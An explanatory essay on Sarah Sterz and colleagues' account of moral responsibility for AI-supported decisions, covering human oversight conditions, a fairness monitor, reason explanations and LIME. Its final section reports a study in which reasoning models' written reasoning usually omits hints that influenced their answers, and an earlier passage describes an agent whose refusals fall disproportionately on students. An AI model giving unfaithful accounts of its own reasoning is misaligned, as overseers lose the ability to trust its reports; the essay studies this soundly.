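# Sarah Sterz on explainability as a means to moral responsibility for AI decisions

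## Sterz's account of moral responsibility and the place of explanations in it

Sarah Sterz is a computer scientist and philosopher at Saarland University in Germany. With Kevin Baum, Holger Hermanns and others, she studies what a person needs in order to be morally responsible for decisions made with the help of AI. A person is morally responsible for an action or outcome when her relation to it can make praise or blame fitting. The group holds that this requires her to know enough about her situation, and that explanations of what the AI system does are one way to give her that knowledge.

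In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an AI system causes harm and nobody can properly be held responsible for it. He had in mind learning machines, whose behavior their makers and operators can no longer predict.

One common remedy is to put a human in the loop, a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision. Software built for this arrangement, which recommends a decision and leaves the choice to a person, is a decision support system. The remedy is weaker than it looks if the person cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Hence the interest in explainability, the property of a system that lets a given person understand why it produced an output. (The words "a given person" matter, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to an admissions officer.)

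### Who wrote what

According to her page at Saarland University, Sterz joined Hermanns's chair in July 2019 and is his doctoral student. She has degrees in both of her subjects and is the main lecturer of "Ethics for Nerds", a philosophy course for computer scientists. The *Our team* page of Explainable Intelligent Systems lists her and Baum as associated researchers. That project, run jointly by Saarland University, the University of Bayreuth and TU Dortmund, studies how explainability contributes to responsible decision-making and other social aims.

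"Sterz's account" is shorthand for a view she developed with co-authors. The definition of responsibility comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which Sterz wrote with Baum, Sebastian Biewer, Hermanns, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, Philip Meinel and Markus Langer, a team from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023, journal version 2024), which Biewer, Baum and Sterz wrote with five others, contains the fairness monitor described below. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the fullest argument in this circle for explanations that state a system's reasons. Sterz did not co-write that paper, but Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith, who did, cite her work and thank her.

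### Power, knowledge and self-control

Sterz and colleagues arrive at moral responsibility through their analysis of human oversight. An oversight person is the human who supervises an AI system and can usually influence it or its effects. They take the main aim of her job to be mitigating risk, and ask what she needs in order to do that reliably. Their answer is that she needs causal power, meaning that some action open to her would avert the risk; epistemic access, meaning that she knows the risk is imminent and which action would avert it; self-control, meaning that she is able to carry out the action; and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to carry it out.

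Three of the four make up their definition of moral responsibility, which they adapt from Merel Noorman's encyclopedia article on computing and responsibility. On this definition a person bears moral responsibility for an aspect of the world, such as a risk or a rejected application, exactly when

1. she has the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to that aspect (causal power),
2. she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation (epistemic access), and
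3. she can decide for any path of action in that situation and, if she does, follow through with it (self-control).

A morally responsible overseer who also has fitting intentions is effective. Sterz and her coauthors summarize this as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." The slogan is true by construction because both definitions use the same three conditions, but that doesn't show they are the right conditions for responsibility. For that, Sterz and her coauthors rely on the philosophical literature, whose common core they adopt as a "rough guardrail".

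Responsibility in this sense is a position someone holds. An overseer can be responsible for a risk before anything has gone wrong and without having acted, since the definition requires only the power to make a difference. This definition is narrower than the ordinary idea of fitting praise and blame, though it plausibly describes when praise and blame become possible.

The definition can be tested on a case from Biewer and colleagues. A large university uses a program, P, to score applicants for its doctoral programme in computer science. P takes three inputs: the position of the applicant's last university in an official ranking, her grade point average and her result in a standardised test. The score estimates how successful she would be as a student. An employee named Unica rejects everyone who scores below a fixed threshold unless she finds a problem with the scoring, so she is both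 the human in the loop and the oversight person.

Unica lacks causal power if she notices that P has scored an applicant absurdly low and clicks "override", but the office that sends out the letters ignores overrides by default. She is then not responsible for the rejection, however well she understands it. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options and put broken stop buttons in the same class. If the override works but leads to an awkward conversation with her superior, the option is unattractive, but she still has causal power and stays responsible. Causal power over an admissions tool requires fairly little. They think it might be enough that the overseer can overwrite or disregard the output and pass problems on to the provider.

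A working override is of little use to Unica if she cannot tell when to use it. She needs to know roughly what P is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Sometimes she also needs social or cultural knowledge. She doesn't need to know everything, as long as she knows enough for the aims of her job. But if P is a black box, a system whose workings she cannot inspect, she has only three numbers and a score, and an unfairly scored applicant may look like all the others. Biewer and colleagues conclude that others usually cannot properly ascribe responsibility to her in this situation.

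Self-control can also fail in more mundane ways. Sterz and colleagues count it as a loss of self-control when a job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. Working through thousands of applications, nearly all of them scored sensibly, could be dull enough to have this effect, and their own example is supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Severe lack of sleep, intoxication and seizures also cause a loss of self-control. Having to act quickly does not do so by itself. On their view, somebody who slams the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker has made a real decision.

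In the final case, Unica meets all three conditions but is a racist who overwrites P's output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. She is fully responsible for what she does, so others can blame her for it, but her oversight is ineffective because she increases the risk she should reduce. Conflicting duties can cause a milder version of this failure. An overseer who must both prevent unfairness and select the strongest candidates may hesitate to correct a score when the correction lets in someone who looks weaker on paper.

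There is a responsibility gap only if nobody involved met all of the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control). If Unica fails one of them, someone else may still be responsible, since the definition allows several people to be responsible for the same thing. The manager who bought a black box and had the overrides disconnected, for example, may well have met all three.

The second condition requires an agent to *have* sufficient knowledge, and this wording causes a problem. Suppose Unica could have spotted an error by opening the applicant's file but didn't bother. She lacked the knowledge, so the definition implies that she is not responsible, which is hard to accept. One repair is to count her as having epistemic access if she was in a position to get the knowledge. Another is to consider the moment when she decided not to look, since she may have met all three conditions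 then (the same repair handles the case of the overseer who turns up drunk). Explanations still matter under either repair, because an explanation that Unica can easily open puts her in a position to know.

### Where explanations come in

Explainability enters this account through the second condition. Sterz and colleagues write that suitable explainability and transparency measures could "arguably" improve the overseer's epistemic access, but they cite other work for this instead of arguing it themselves. In one of the cited works, *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* (2021), Sterz, Baum, Lauber-Rönsberg and Hermanns group explainability with transparency, traceability, interpretability and similar properties under the name "perspicuity", and propose treating perspicuity as a distinct class of software quality.

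Later, the 2024 paper lists sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and marks which of the four conditions each factor usually affects. "System understandability", its heading for explainable AI, covers inherently transparent algorithms, explanations of outputs, what-if analyses and log files. The paper links this factor only to epistemic access. Ten other factors also help with epistemic access, while exhaustion, time pressure and automation bias (the habit of relying on a system's output instead of looking for oneself) harm it. Some of the sixteen factors apply to Unica as follows.

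| Factor | What it could mean for Unica | Conditions it usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention options | An override that works | Causal power |
| System understandability | An explanation of why P gave an applicant her score | Epistemic access |
| Preselection of outputs | Software that picks out the scores worth checking | Epistemic access |
| Independent thinking | Judging an application before seeing P's score | Epistemic access |
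| Domain expertise | Long experience with doctoral students | Causal power, epistemic access |
| Training | Practice on cases that P got wrong | All four |

These links are the team's considered judgement. They concede that the right condition for some factors depends on the context, and that some links would need considerable empirical research.

If the account is right, no explanation can make up for a missing power to intervene. A perfect explanation of why P marked an applicant down would help Unica understand the decision, but she still could not change it if the override were disconnected. A university that adds explanations to a system its staff cannot overrule has not made them responsible for the results.

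This account does not make explanations necessary either. An experienced admissions officer who reads each file before looking at the score may catch P's mistakes without knowing how P works. How much knowledge is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open. Their definition alone therefore cannot settle whether a particular overseer needs an explanation.

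On Sterz's account, a person was responsible for a past event if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it at the time. An explanation that Unica receives after sending the rejection letter therefore cannot change what she knew when she sent it. It may still help an investigator work out what she could have known, and it may help Unica with the next applicant.

European law requires both knowledge and power. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the overseers of high-risk systems to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the uses for which the EU postponed such duties in July 2026, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives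 their new date as 2 December 2027.

### A fairness monitor

The same group has worked out one alternative source of knowledge in detail. Biewer and colleagues designed a monitor that runs alongside P and warns Unica about individual scores. It feeds inputs to P and reads the outputs, without examining P's internal workings.

The monitor rests on the old rule that one should treat like cases alike. To make the rule precise somebody has to fix what the authors call a fairness contract. It consists of a measure $d_{In}$ of how different two applicants are, a measure $d_{Out}$ of how different two scores are, and a function $f$ that turns any difference between applicants into the largest acceptable difference between their scores. P is fair to an actual applicant $i$ if, for every possible applicant $i'$,

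$$d_{Out}(P(i), P(i')) \le f(d_{In}(i, i')).$$

An earlier definition by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues applied to every pair of conceivable inputs and allowed only a fixed multiple of the input distance on the right-hand side. In the new version, $f$ can take other shapes, and the monitor checks only people who have actually applied. It compares each of them with invented applicants, because if it compared only real ones, Unica would discover an unfair score only when a suitably similar person happened to apply.

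The monitor cannot try every possible $i'$, so it searches. It starts from the applicant, generates an altered version of her, runs P on that version and computes $f(d_{In}) - d_{Out}$, the margin left before the two scores differ by more than the contract allows. It moves towards versions with smaller margins, occasionally accepts one with a larger margin, and stops when its time runs out. Unica then sees P's score for the applicant, the counterpart with the smallest margin found, and that margin divided by the limit $f(d_{In})$. A value between 0 and 1 means the search found no violation. A value of −2 means the two scores are three times as far apart as the contract allows.

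In the paper's invented example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. Alexa has a low score and faces rejection, but her counterpart, who differs from her only in attending the university ranked one place below hers, scores far higher. Unica investigates and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not true of the other university. John has an average score and a counterpart who scores much lower. His file shows an infamous online university, a grade average of 1.8 and 13% in the test, and Unica rejects him. The third, Eugene, probably scored too high, but he would have passed the threshold anyway.

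Unica learns from the monitor that an applicant nearly identical to Alexa would have scored much higher, but not why P gave Alexa a low score. Her own research leads her to suspect racial discrimination. Biewer and colleagues place their method within explainable AI, and the pair of applicants is an explanation of a sort, because it shows a change that would have altered the result. But it does not show which considerations P relied on, since two programs that work quite differently inside could produce exactly the same pair.

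A negative value proves that P violates the contract, but a positive one is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a violation. The authors therefore warn against displaying a positive value as if it certified fairness. It is an open question which contracts are suitable, and a badly chosen $f$ would make the monitor raise false alarms or fail to raise alarms when it should. The monitor also misses unfairness between groups and unfairness that arises outside P. The authors call the admissions case a toy example and left tests with real decision-makers for later, so their claim that the monitor gives overseers better knowledge is supported by reasoning but not yet by such tests.

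How far such a monitor can replace explanations depends on what an overseer has to know. Biewer and colleagues describe the required knowledge as well-justified beliefs about the results of one's decision, and Unica should at least have good grounds to believe that her decisions do not add to the unfairness in the world. A reliable monitor could give her those grounds. Sterz and colleagues require knowledge of the whole decision situation, including an understanding of what the system is doing. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith go further and hold that a person in Unica's place needs the system's reasons.

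## The argument that a responsible decision-maker needs the system's reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues build their case on a hiring decision. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management position, and April, a Black woman, applies for it. If Herbert rejected her because of her race and gender, others could rightly blame him. In a second version of the case, his company uses a fully automated system to rank applicants, and the system puts April last because she is a Black woman. The wrong looks much the same, but it is hard to say who committed it.

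By responsibility they mean fitting praise or blame itself, with the anger or gratitude that goes with it, and not only the position that Sterz's three conditions describe. Their argument has four premises:

1. When an AI-supported decision does serious moral harm, there should be someone whom others can fittingly blame for it.
2. The developers and buyers of the system often do not qualify, so there often has to be a human in the loop who makes the decision.
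3. That person is responsible for discriminating only if she was in a position to know that she was discriminating.
4. When she and the system disagree and her own reasons are inconclusive, she cannot settle the matter without an explanation of the recommendation.

It follows that a human in the loop often needs an explanation to be responsible for her decisions. Sterz and her co-authors present explanations as one good way of securing responsibility, and in some settings the best or only way.

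### Why there should be a human in the loop

The first premise rests partly on incentives. If Herbert can expect blame for a discriminatory rejection, he has a motive to check the recommendation before he follows it. Blaming the developer would also create a motive, but only for the developer, and the many companies that bought the system could go on using it carelessly for as long as it stayed on the market.

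The other argument appeals to justice. Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. If the responsibility gap stays open, April has nobody to blame either, even though many people contributed to the system that harmed her, and this seems wrong. They consider whether April might be content with someone who can give reasons for the decision and regret it, but answer that she should also be able to direct fitting resentment at someone. This is an appeal to intuition, as they more or less admit when they call their two arguments "initial motivations".

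For the second premise, they distinguish direct from indirect responsibility. In a fully automated process nobody makes the particular decision, so nobody is directly responsible for it. A person is indirectly responsible for an outcome if she is directly responsible for something else that led to it, such as her own ignorance. A developer who skipped the tests for bias would be indirectly responsible for April's rejection.

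Often, though, there is no obvious culprit. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the fault could lie with the carmaker, the sensor supplier or the company that ran the car, or with any of the people who work for them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It can be hard to find out who is responsible, and possibly nobody is. Companies can exploit this confusion to avoid blame.

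The harm may also have been unforeseeable. In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!*, a short restatement of the argument, Schmidt imagines developers who test for bias and find none, and a company that buys the system because a trusted independent body has certified it. The bias shows up only in rare combinations of race and gender. Finally, if the system is the least biased one that anybody could build, and better than any human recruiter, its makers have done nothing wrong even though it still treats a few people unfairly.

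A human in the loop gives April an obvious person to turn to. But Herbert is not at fault just because he is easy to find, and a cynical company could employ him mainly to take the blame. The third and fourth premises are relevant to this worry because they state what Herbert must have before it is fair to blame him.

Sterz and her co-authors allow exceptions. A film recommendation on a streaming service might be discriminatory, but the stakes are too low to justify a person checking each one. If self-driving cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, and critical situations leave no time to hand over control, it may be right to accept a responsibility gap. They make no such exception for lethal autonomous weapons, because they think the stakes are too high.

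### What Herbert is in a position to know

The third premise applies the epistemic condition. In the version Baum and colleagues use, an agent must at least be in a position to know her action "under relevant descriptions". For example, someone might flip a switch to turn on the light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocute her neighbour. We can describe this one action as turning on the light or as electrocuting the neighbour. She was in a position to know it only under the first description, so she is not directly responsible for it under the second.

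Herbert can be in the same position. Suppose he follows a biased recommendation to reject April, but the system's accreditation gives him good grounds to think the system is unbiased. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Since his ignorance is not his fault, he is not indirectly responsible for the discrimination either.

An explanation that named April's race and gender would change this at once. The system might instead rely on proxies, such as her college, hobbies and zip code. A list of these could still lead Herbert to wonder whether the college is historically Black and to check how the system rated similar candidates. He would then be in a position to know that following the recommendation may well be discriminatory.

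That last step weakens the premise a little. If Herbert only needs to know that a rejection *may* be discriminatory, he could get some of that knowledge by reading about biased hiring software. The explanation still helps, because a suspicious list of factors in April's own case is much stronger evidence than a general warning. But a manager who knows about the danger and follows the system anyway looks reckless, and people blame each other for recklessness.

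The fourth premise needs a more detailed example. The system now recommends three finalists. April is not among them, though she made the top ten. Herbert has already reviewed those ten applications himself and put her in his top three, because she has more relevant work experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These are good reasons, but weak enough that a contrary recommendation could reasonably make him doubt his judgement.

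Herbert cannot tell whether the system has a bug, is biased against women of colour, or has found something he missed, such as that applicants with this combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He cannot weigh its reasons against his own, so the authors argue that his choice is arbitrary whichever way he decides. He also cannot pursue his goals competently. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know whether to keep April or drop her.

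Putting a human in the loop without explanations therefore creates a dilemma. If Herbert agrees with the system, or his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation does not change what he does, so the system is pointless. If he disagrees and his reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, but it also undermines the knowledge he needs to be responsible for it.

Scott Robbins, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that explanations make the system redundant too. He argues that they are useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, in which case ordinary automation would be enough. One possible reply is that Herbert, in the hiring case, could not have listed the pattern about quick departures in advance, but can judge whether it is a fair ground for rejection once he sees it. He can also recognise race as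 an unfair ground without having a complete list of fair ones.

### Whether a track record would do instead

Herbert might settle the disagreement by asking how often he and the system have been right before. Some invented numbers, which are not from Baum and colleagues, illustrate how far this would get him. Suppose that every decision is a yes or a no and that the two make their errors independently. If Herbert is right in a proportion $h$ of all decisions and the system in a proportion $s$, then the share of their disagreements in which Herbert is right is

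$$\frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s)+(1-h)s}.$$

If Herbert and the system are each right 80% of the time, Herbert alone is right in 16% of all decisions and the system alone in another 16%, so he is right in half of their disagreements. If the system is right 90% of the time, the figures are 8% and 18%, and he is right in about 31% of their disagreements. That percentage would be even lower if the two tended to make the same mistakes, for example because the system had learned from his past decisions.

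The paper addresses this objection in a footnote. It grants that a track record sometimes helps, but says that in many situations the two records are equally good or bad. A record can also be hard to establish for a task like picking the best applicant, because a company seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done.

Herbert can learn something from the system's verdict even if their records are equal. The figure of one half is an average over all disagreements, but in April's case he says yes and the system says no. If only one applicant in ten belongs on the shortlist, and both judges are as reliable with strong applicants as with weak ones, their opposing verdicts cancel out and leave a 10% chance that April belongs there. Agreement is useful too. Two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time are right in about 94% of the cases where they agree, so Herbert could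 spend less time on those.

With the 90% system, Herbert has a good reason to defer. We normally hold people responsible for acting on odds like these. For example, a doctor who prescribes the drug that works for most patients is responsible for prescribing it. A better record can therefore remove the arbitrariness in the fourth premise, at least for someone whose only aim is to pick the right candidate. It also raises the question of why Herbert is needed, since he would do best to defer whenever his own reasons are inconclusive.

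But Herbert cannot tell from the record whether he is discriminating. Suppose the 90% system has judged 1,000 applicants and got 100 wrong. If 50 of the applicants were Black women and it misjudged 40 of them, it was right about only one Black woman in five, which the overall figure does not show. Herbert could defer to the system, choose sensibly by the odds, and still not know that he was treating April unfairly. The objection is therefore weaker against the third premise than against the fourth.

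However, he could get what he lacks from something other than an explanation. Separate error rates for each group would reveal the pattern if the company had the data, though Baum and colleagues point out that developers often have no data on protected characteristics. A fairness monitor like the one Biewer and colleagues designed might also flag April's case.

A second human opinion would help less with this, because a colleague could tell Herbert whether April is a strong candidate but not why the system rejected her. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, suggest that a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the machine's can consult another physician. The first physician has to make a diagnosis before seeing the machine's, and Kempt and Nagel note the temptation to work backwards from the machine's answer instead. On the invented numbers,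 a colleague who is independently right 80% of the time would raise Herbert's chance of being right from 50% to 80% if he let her break the tie.

### Why the explanation should state reasons

Baum and colleagues accept that several kinds of explanation could make Herbert responsible if he interpreted them properly. They prefer reason explanations because people already use them to settle disagreements with one another.

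Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations someone relied on. If a person eats spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron, its supposed iron content is her motivating reason but not a normative reason to eat it. A reason explanation gives motivating reasons. Herbert needs these because the system can be wrong, and he can spot a mistaken or irrelevant consideration only if the explanation includes it.

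The argument uses a functional reading of motivating reasons, on which a piece of information is a motivating reason for a software system if it plays a certain role in determining the output. The system doesn't have to be aware of anything, and the explanation doesn't have to mention everything that contributed. When people explain what they did, they too usually pick out the one or two considerations that matter most in the context.

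Once Herbert has the system's reasons, he can find out what they disagree about. In a *disagreement of fact*, he and the system represent the world differently. He may think that April has more relevant experience than the other applicants while the system's data imply that she has less, and he can look this up. In a *disagreement of relation*, they agree on the facts but may give a fact different weight, take it to favour opposite decisions, or disagree about whether it strengthens, weakens or cancels another reason. The pattern about quick departures leads to a disagreement of this kind, since it turns April's individual strengths into a joint reason against hiring her.

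In the most elaborate example, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and both Herbert and the system have this information. In the system, the bribe works as a "disabler", which cancels the Yale degree as a reason to hire her. It also counts against her directly, as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who in this version has a low moral character, agrees that the degree no longer counts. But he sees the bribe as a point in her favour, because it suggests a rich and well-connected family that could be useful to the company.

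Suppose that Herbert receives only a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result. Here, the explanation is that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. Herbert learns from this that the bribe mattered, but not whether it cancelled the degree as a reason in April's favour, counted against her directly, or did both. He would accept one of these roles and reject the other. A reason explanation would state each role and how strong each reason was.

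The example shows that one counterfactual is not enough, but several might be. If the bribe merely cancels the degree, April should score the same as an otherwise identical applicant who never went to Yale. If it also counts against her, she should score lower. Herbert could work out these roles from such comparisons with some effort, and Baum and colleagues claim only that other forms of explanation make disagreements "much harder" to resolve. Their argument supports a preference for reason explanations but doesn't show that other kinds would be inadequate.

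A reason explanation does not necessarily improve Herbert's decision. He may read the system's objection to the bribe, decide that the system underrates good connections, and so hire April. The authors say that he meets the epistemic condition whether he decides well or badly. Because he had the explanation, others can blame him if he decides badly.

### Other ways to close the gap

According to the second premise, if nobody could have foreseen April's rejection, it may be that nobody is responsible for it. Kiener denies this in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). On his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. He calls this answerability "strict" because it does not depend on fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be appalling for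 the driver to shrug and walk away. The parents are entitled to an answer from him, even if all he can say is that he did his best and it was not enough.

Kiener holds that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has obligations of this kind, such as guarding against discrimination by a hiring algorithm. When such an algorithm wrongs April, its engineers, its testers and Herbert are therefore all likely to be answerable. Each is *fully* answerable, since responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. Kiener sees an "abundance" of responsibility where others see a gap. The problem of many hands then returns as a practical problem, because it is impractical to demand answers from everybody and arbitrary to pick out a few.

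If Kiener is right, Herbert does not need the system's reasons to be responsible, because people can answer for their part in a harm without a detailed account of how it happened. But this kind of responsibility is weaker than the kind Baum and colleagues are after. It entitles April to an answer and leaves open whether she may blame anyone. Kiener asks in response why we would still need blame, unless an inquiry found real fault, if we had a fair and workable practice of answering to one another. The dispute is therefore about the first premise. Kiener has a plausible case on incentives, because people who expect to have to answer for harm have a motive to be careful, but whether April is owed someone to resent is harder to settle.

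Buddeberg (2026) makes a different complaint in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Drawing on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young, she argues that responsibility is more than liability for a particular harm. Everyone who takes part in unjust processes, or benefits from them, shares a responsibility to expose and change them, to a degree that depends on their power. Young observed that a model based on individual liability lets people excuse themselves by pleading ignorance, and under the third premise Herbert has that excuse.

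Shared responsibility could address the skewed data behind many biased systems, which blaming Herbert does not. But it gives April no particular person to hold to account, and Buddeberg offers it as a supplement to individual responsibility. She also welcomes humans in the loop, provided they understand the system's proposals, can consider the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time. She doubts that companies can always find such people. In a footnote, she adds that explainable AI might make the human in the loop less necessary, whereas Baum and colleagues think that person needs explanations to be useful.

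### Agents that act without approval

The argument so far assumes that somebody decides each case. This assumption often fails for AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the human in the loop as a gate, because the process produces no decision without her. A human *on* the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default but she can stop or redirect it. If Herbert had to approve every step an agent took, there would be little point in having the agent.

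In September 2026 Baum returned to the problem with Kiener, Langer and Laux in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence and deals with dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines some meetings, each for a sensible reason. But a disproportionate share of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

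They propose that she exercise oversight before the agent acts. She writes a "normative agenda" which sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider and when it must hand a matter back to her. Later she checks the agent's record, including the justifications it produced, against the agenda and revises the agenda. In the 2022 argument, Herbert receives the system's reasons before he decides. Here the leader gives the system her reasons before it acts and receives its reasons afterwards, when she can use them only to improve later decisions.

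The form of responsibility also changes. The leader did not foresee or control the particular refusal that left a student without supervision, but under the new account her responsibility does not depend on that. The relevant question is whether her agenda and checks were adequate to her role. She is strictly answerable in Kiener's sense even if they were, and she becomes open to blame if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Baum therefore now defends, for agents, something similar to the answerability that he and his earlier co-authors thought was not enough for April. This is not a retraction, since the new paper deals with systems for which approving each step defeats the purpose. But the second premise, as it stands, no longer holds for those systems.

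The approach has drawbacks, some of which the authors raise. Agendas and inspection records can become formalities that satisfy regulators without controlling anything. The technology may also be unable to make an agent follow its agenda reliably, in which case they think people should hold off deploying it in high-risk settings. They leave aside cases where several agents interact or several people share the oversight.

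Part of the 2022 argument can still apply to an agent working under an agenda, because the agenda can require the agent to stop and consult a person at chosen points. A company that let an agent run its hiring could require this before every rejection. If the agent proposed to reject April, that decision would again go through Herbert, and he would need to know the agent's reasons.

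## Whether AI systems can give their reasons and whether people can use them

Herbert can learn the system's reasons only if it has reasons and some method can find them. Baum and colleagues interpret motivating reasons functionally, so on their definition the system does have reasons. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that this is a mistake.

### Whether there are reasons to report

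Philosophers disagree about what makes something a person's reason. On causal or dispositional views, a person's reason is a state that causes her action or disposes her to it. But hunger may cause someone to snap at a colleague without being her reason, because she doesn't take it to count in favour of snapping. Graff thinks it is unclear how the internal states of a black box could amount to taking one thing to count in favour of another.

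On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows what was good about a decision from the decision-maker's perspective, and whoever gives it should be able to answer further questions. If Herbert rejects an applicant because she would soon leave, she can ask why that matters to him, and he can reply that replacing people is expensive. Such answers presuppose a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which Graff argues black-box models lack. On this view, the outputs of explainable AI are better understood as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, and calling them reasons may lead users to rely on them too much.

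The dispute is partly about words, since Baum and colleagues may define "motivating reason" as they like. But they also want Herbert to compare the system's reasons with his own, much as he would with a colleague's, and a definition can't guarantee that this comparison makes sense.

In their talk *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons. They begin with the fact that people adopt these systems because they perform so well. The 2022 paper suggests how the argument might continue. A hiring system that picks good candidates in a wide range of situations is not just lucky. Its outputs must depend on facts that really favour those candidates, so it seems natural to describe it as responding to reasons. However, a thermostat also responds reliably to a fact that favours turning on the heating, and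 nobody asks for its reasons. Reliability shows that a system's outputs track reasons, but showing that the system *treats* something as a reason requires a further argument.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends viewing some AI systems as intentional agents. It points out that intentional explanations describe an agent as having several options and a mechanism for choosing among them. Such explanations can therefore show why the agent did one thing *rather than* another, which is what Herbert wants to know about April and the three finalists. How much this adds depends on the system. If a program multiplies three numbers by fixed weights, the formula already explains everything it does. For an agent that plans and revises its steps, an explanation in terms of goals and options may be the only manageable one. Graff's objection is therefore more convincing for a simple scoring system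 than for an agent.

Even if Graff is right, Herbert can still find out that he is discriminating. For that, he needs to know that April's race lowered her score, which he can learn from a causal explanation. Graff's objection is stronger against the claim that reason explanations are the best kind.

Defenders of simplified explanations often reply that people also explain their own decisions incompletely. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, grants that explainable AI has put ease of understanding before completeness and even realism, and argues that this is broadly right. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison with people. Someone who gives a reason often regulates her later conduct by it. If Herbert tells April that the job requires five years of experience, he will feel some pressure to apply the same standard to the next applicant. An explanation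 that a separate program produces after the fact puts no such pressure on a hiring system.

### How LIME approximates a reason

Baum and colleagues admit that a neural network may have no decision process in the relevant sense, or one that nobody can access or understand. They propose to approximate the network with a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations for similar inputs. They model this proposal on LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016.

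To explain April's score, LIME generates many altered versions of her application, runs the hiring system on each, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. It then looks for the linear formula that best reproduces the results. In a simplified form, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j\Bigr)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the system's score for the altered application $z$, $\pi(z)$ measures how close $z$ is to April's own application, and $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$. The explanation consists of the features with the largest weights. Baum and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose output "wolf" turns out to depend on the snow in the picture. A person who sees this knows at once that something is wrong.

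Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, call such explanations rationalisations. A straight line that matches a curve near one point drifts away from it elsewhere, so the formula for one applicant will not fit another. Suppose that a system scores $x$ years of experience as $10x - x^2$. The slope is $10 - 2x$, so each extra year adds about 6 points near two years and removes about 6 near eight. LIME would therefore list experience in favour of an applicant with two years and against an applicant with eight.

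This difference need not be a fault. The same fact can count for one person and against another, and here both explanations would be accurate. The greater difficulty is that a linear formula cannot represent the roles which Baum and colleagues want Herbert to see. In their bribery example, the bribe both disables April's Yale degree and counts against her. Let the degree be worth 3 points, the direct penalty 2 points, and the degree nothing if there was a bribe. (These numbers are invented.)

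| Yale degree | Bribe | System's score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| Yes | Yes | −2 |

If LIME gave the four cases equal weight, its best linear formula would assign +1.5 to the degree and −3.5 to the bribe. Herbert would conclude that the degree had helped April a little, when in her case it had not helped at all. A formula with an extra term for the combination of degree and bribe would fit all four rows exactly and show both roles. Baum and colleagues say that LIME's outputs are not yet reason explanations but good starting points for them, and the example shows that a better method would have to account for such combinations.

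Their proposal also contains a tension. They require a reason explanation to name information that actually contributed to the output, and rule out confabulation. Yet when a system has no reasoning process, they allow an explanation to be constructed from outside by interpreting the system's behaviour. Even if such an explanation predicts the system's outputs very well, that doesn't show that the system works as described.

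### What language models state about themselves

If the system were a language model, Herbert could ask it why it had rejected April and get a fluent answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), such answers can be misleading. The model produces the explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation may not be based on the information that determined the decision.

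In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had evidently influenced these answers, so an honest account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. On the functional reading, the hint was a motivating reason, and the models usually left it out.

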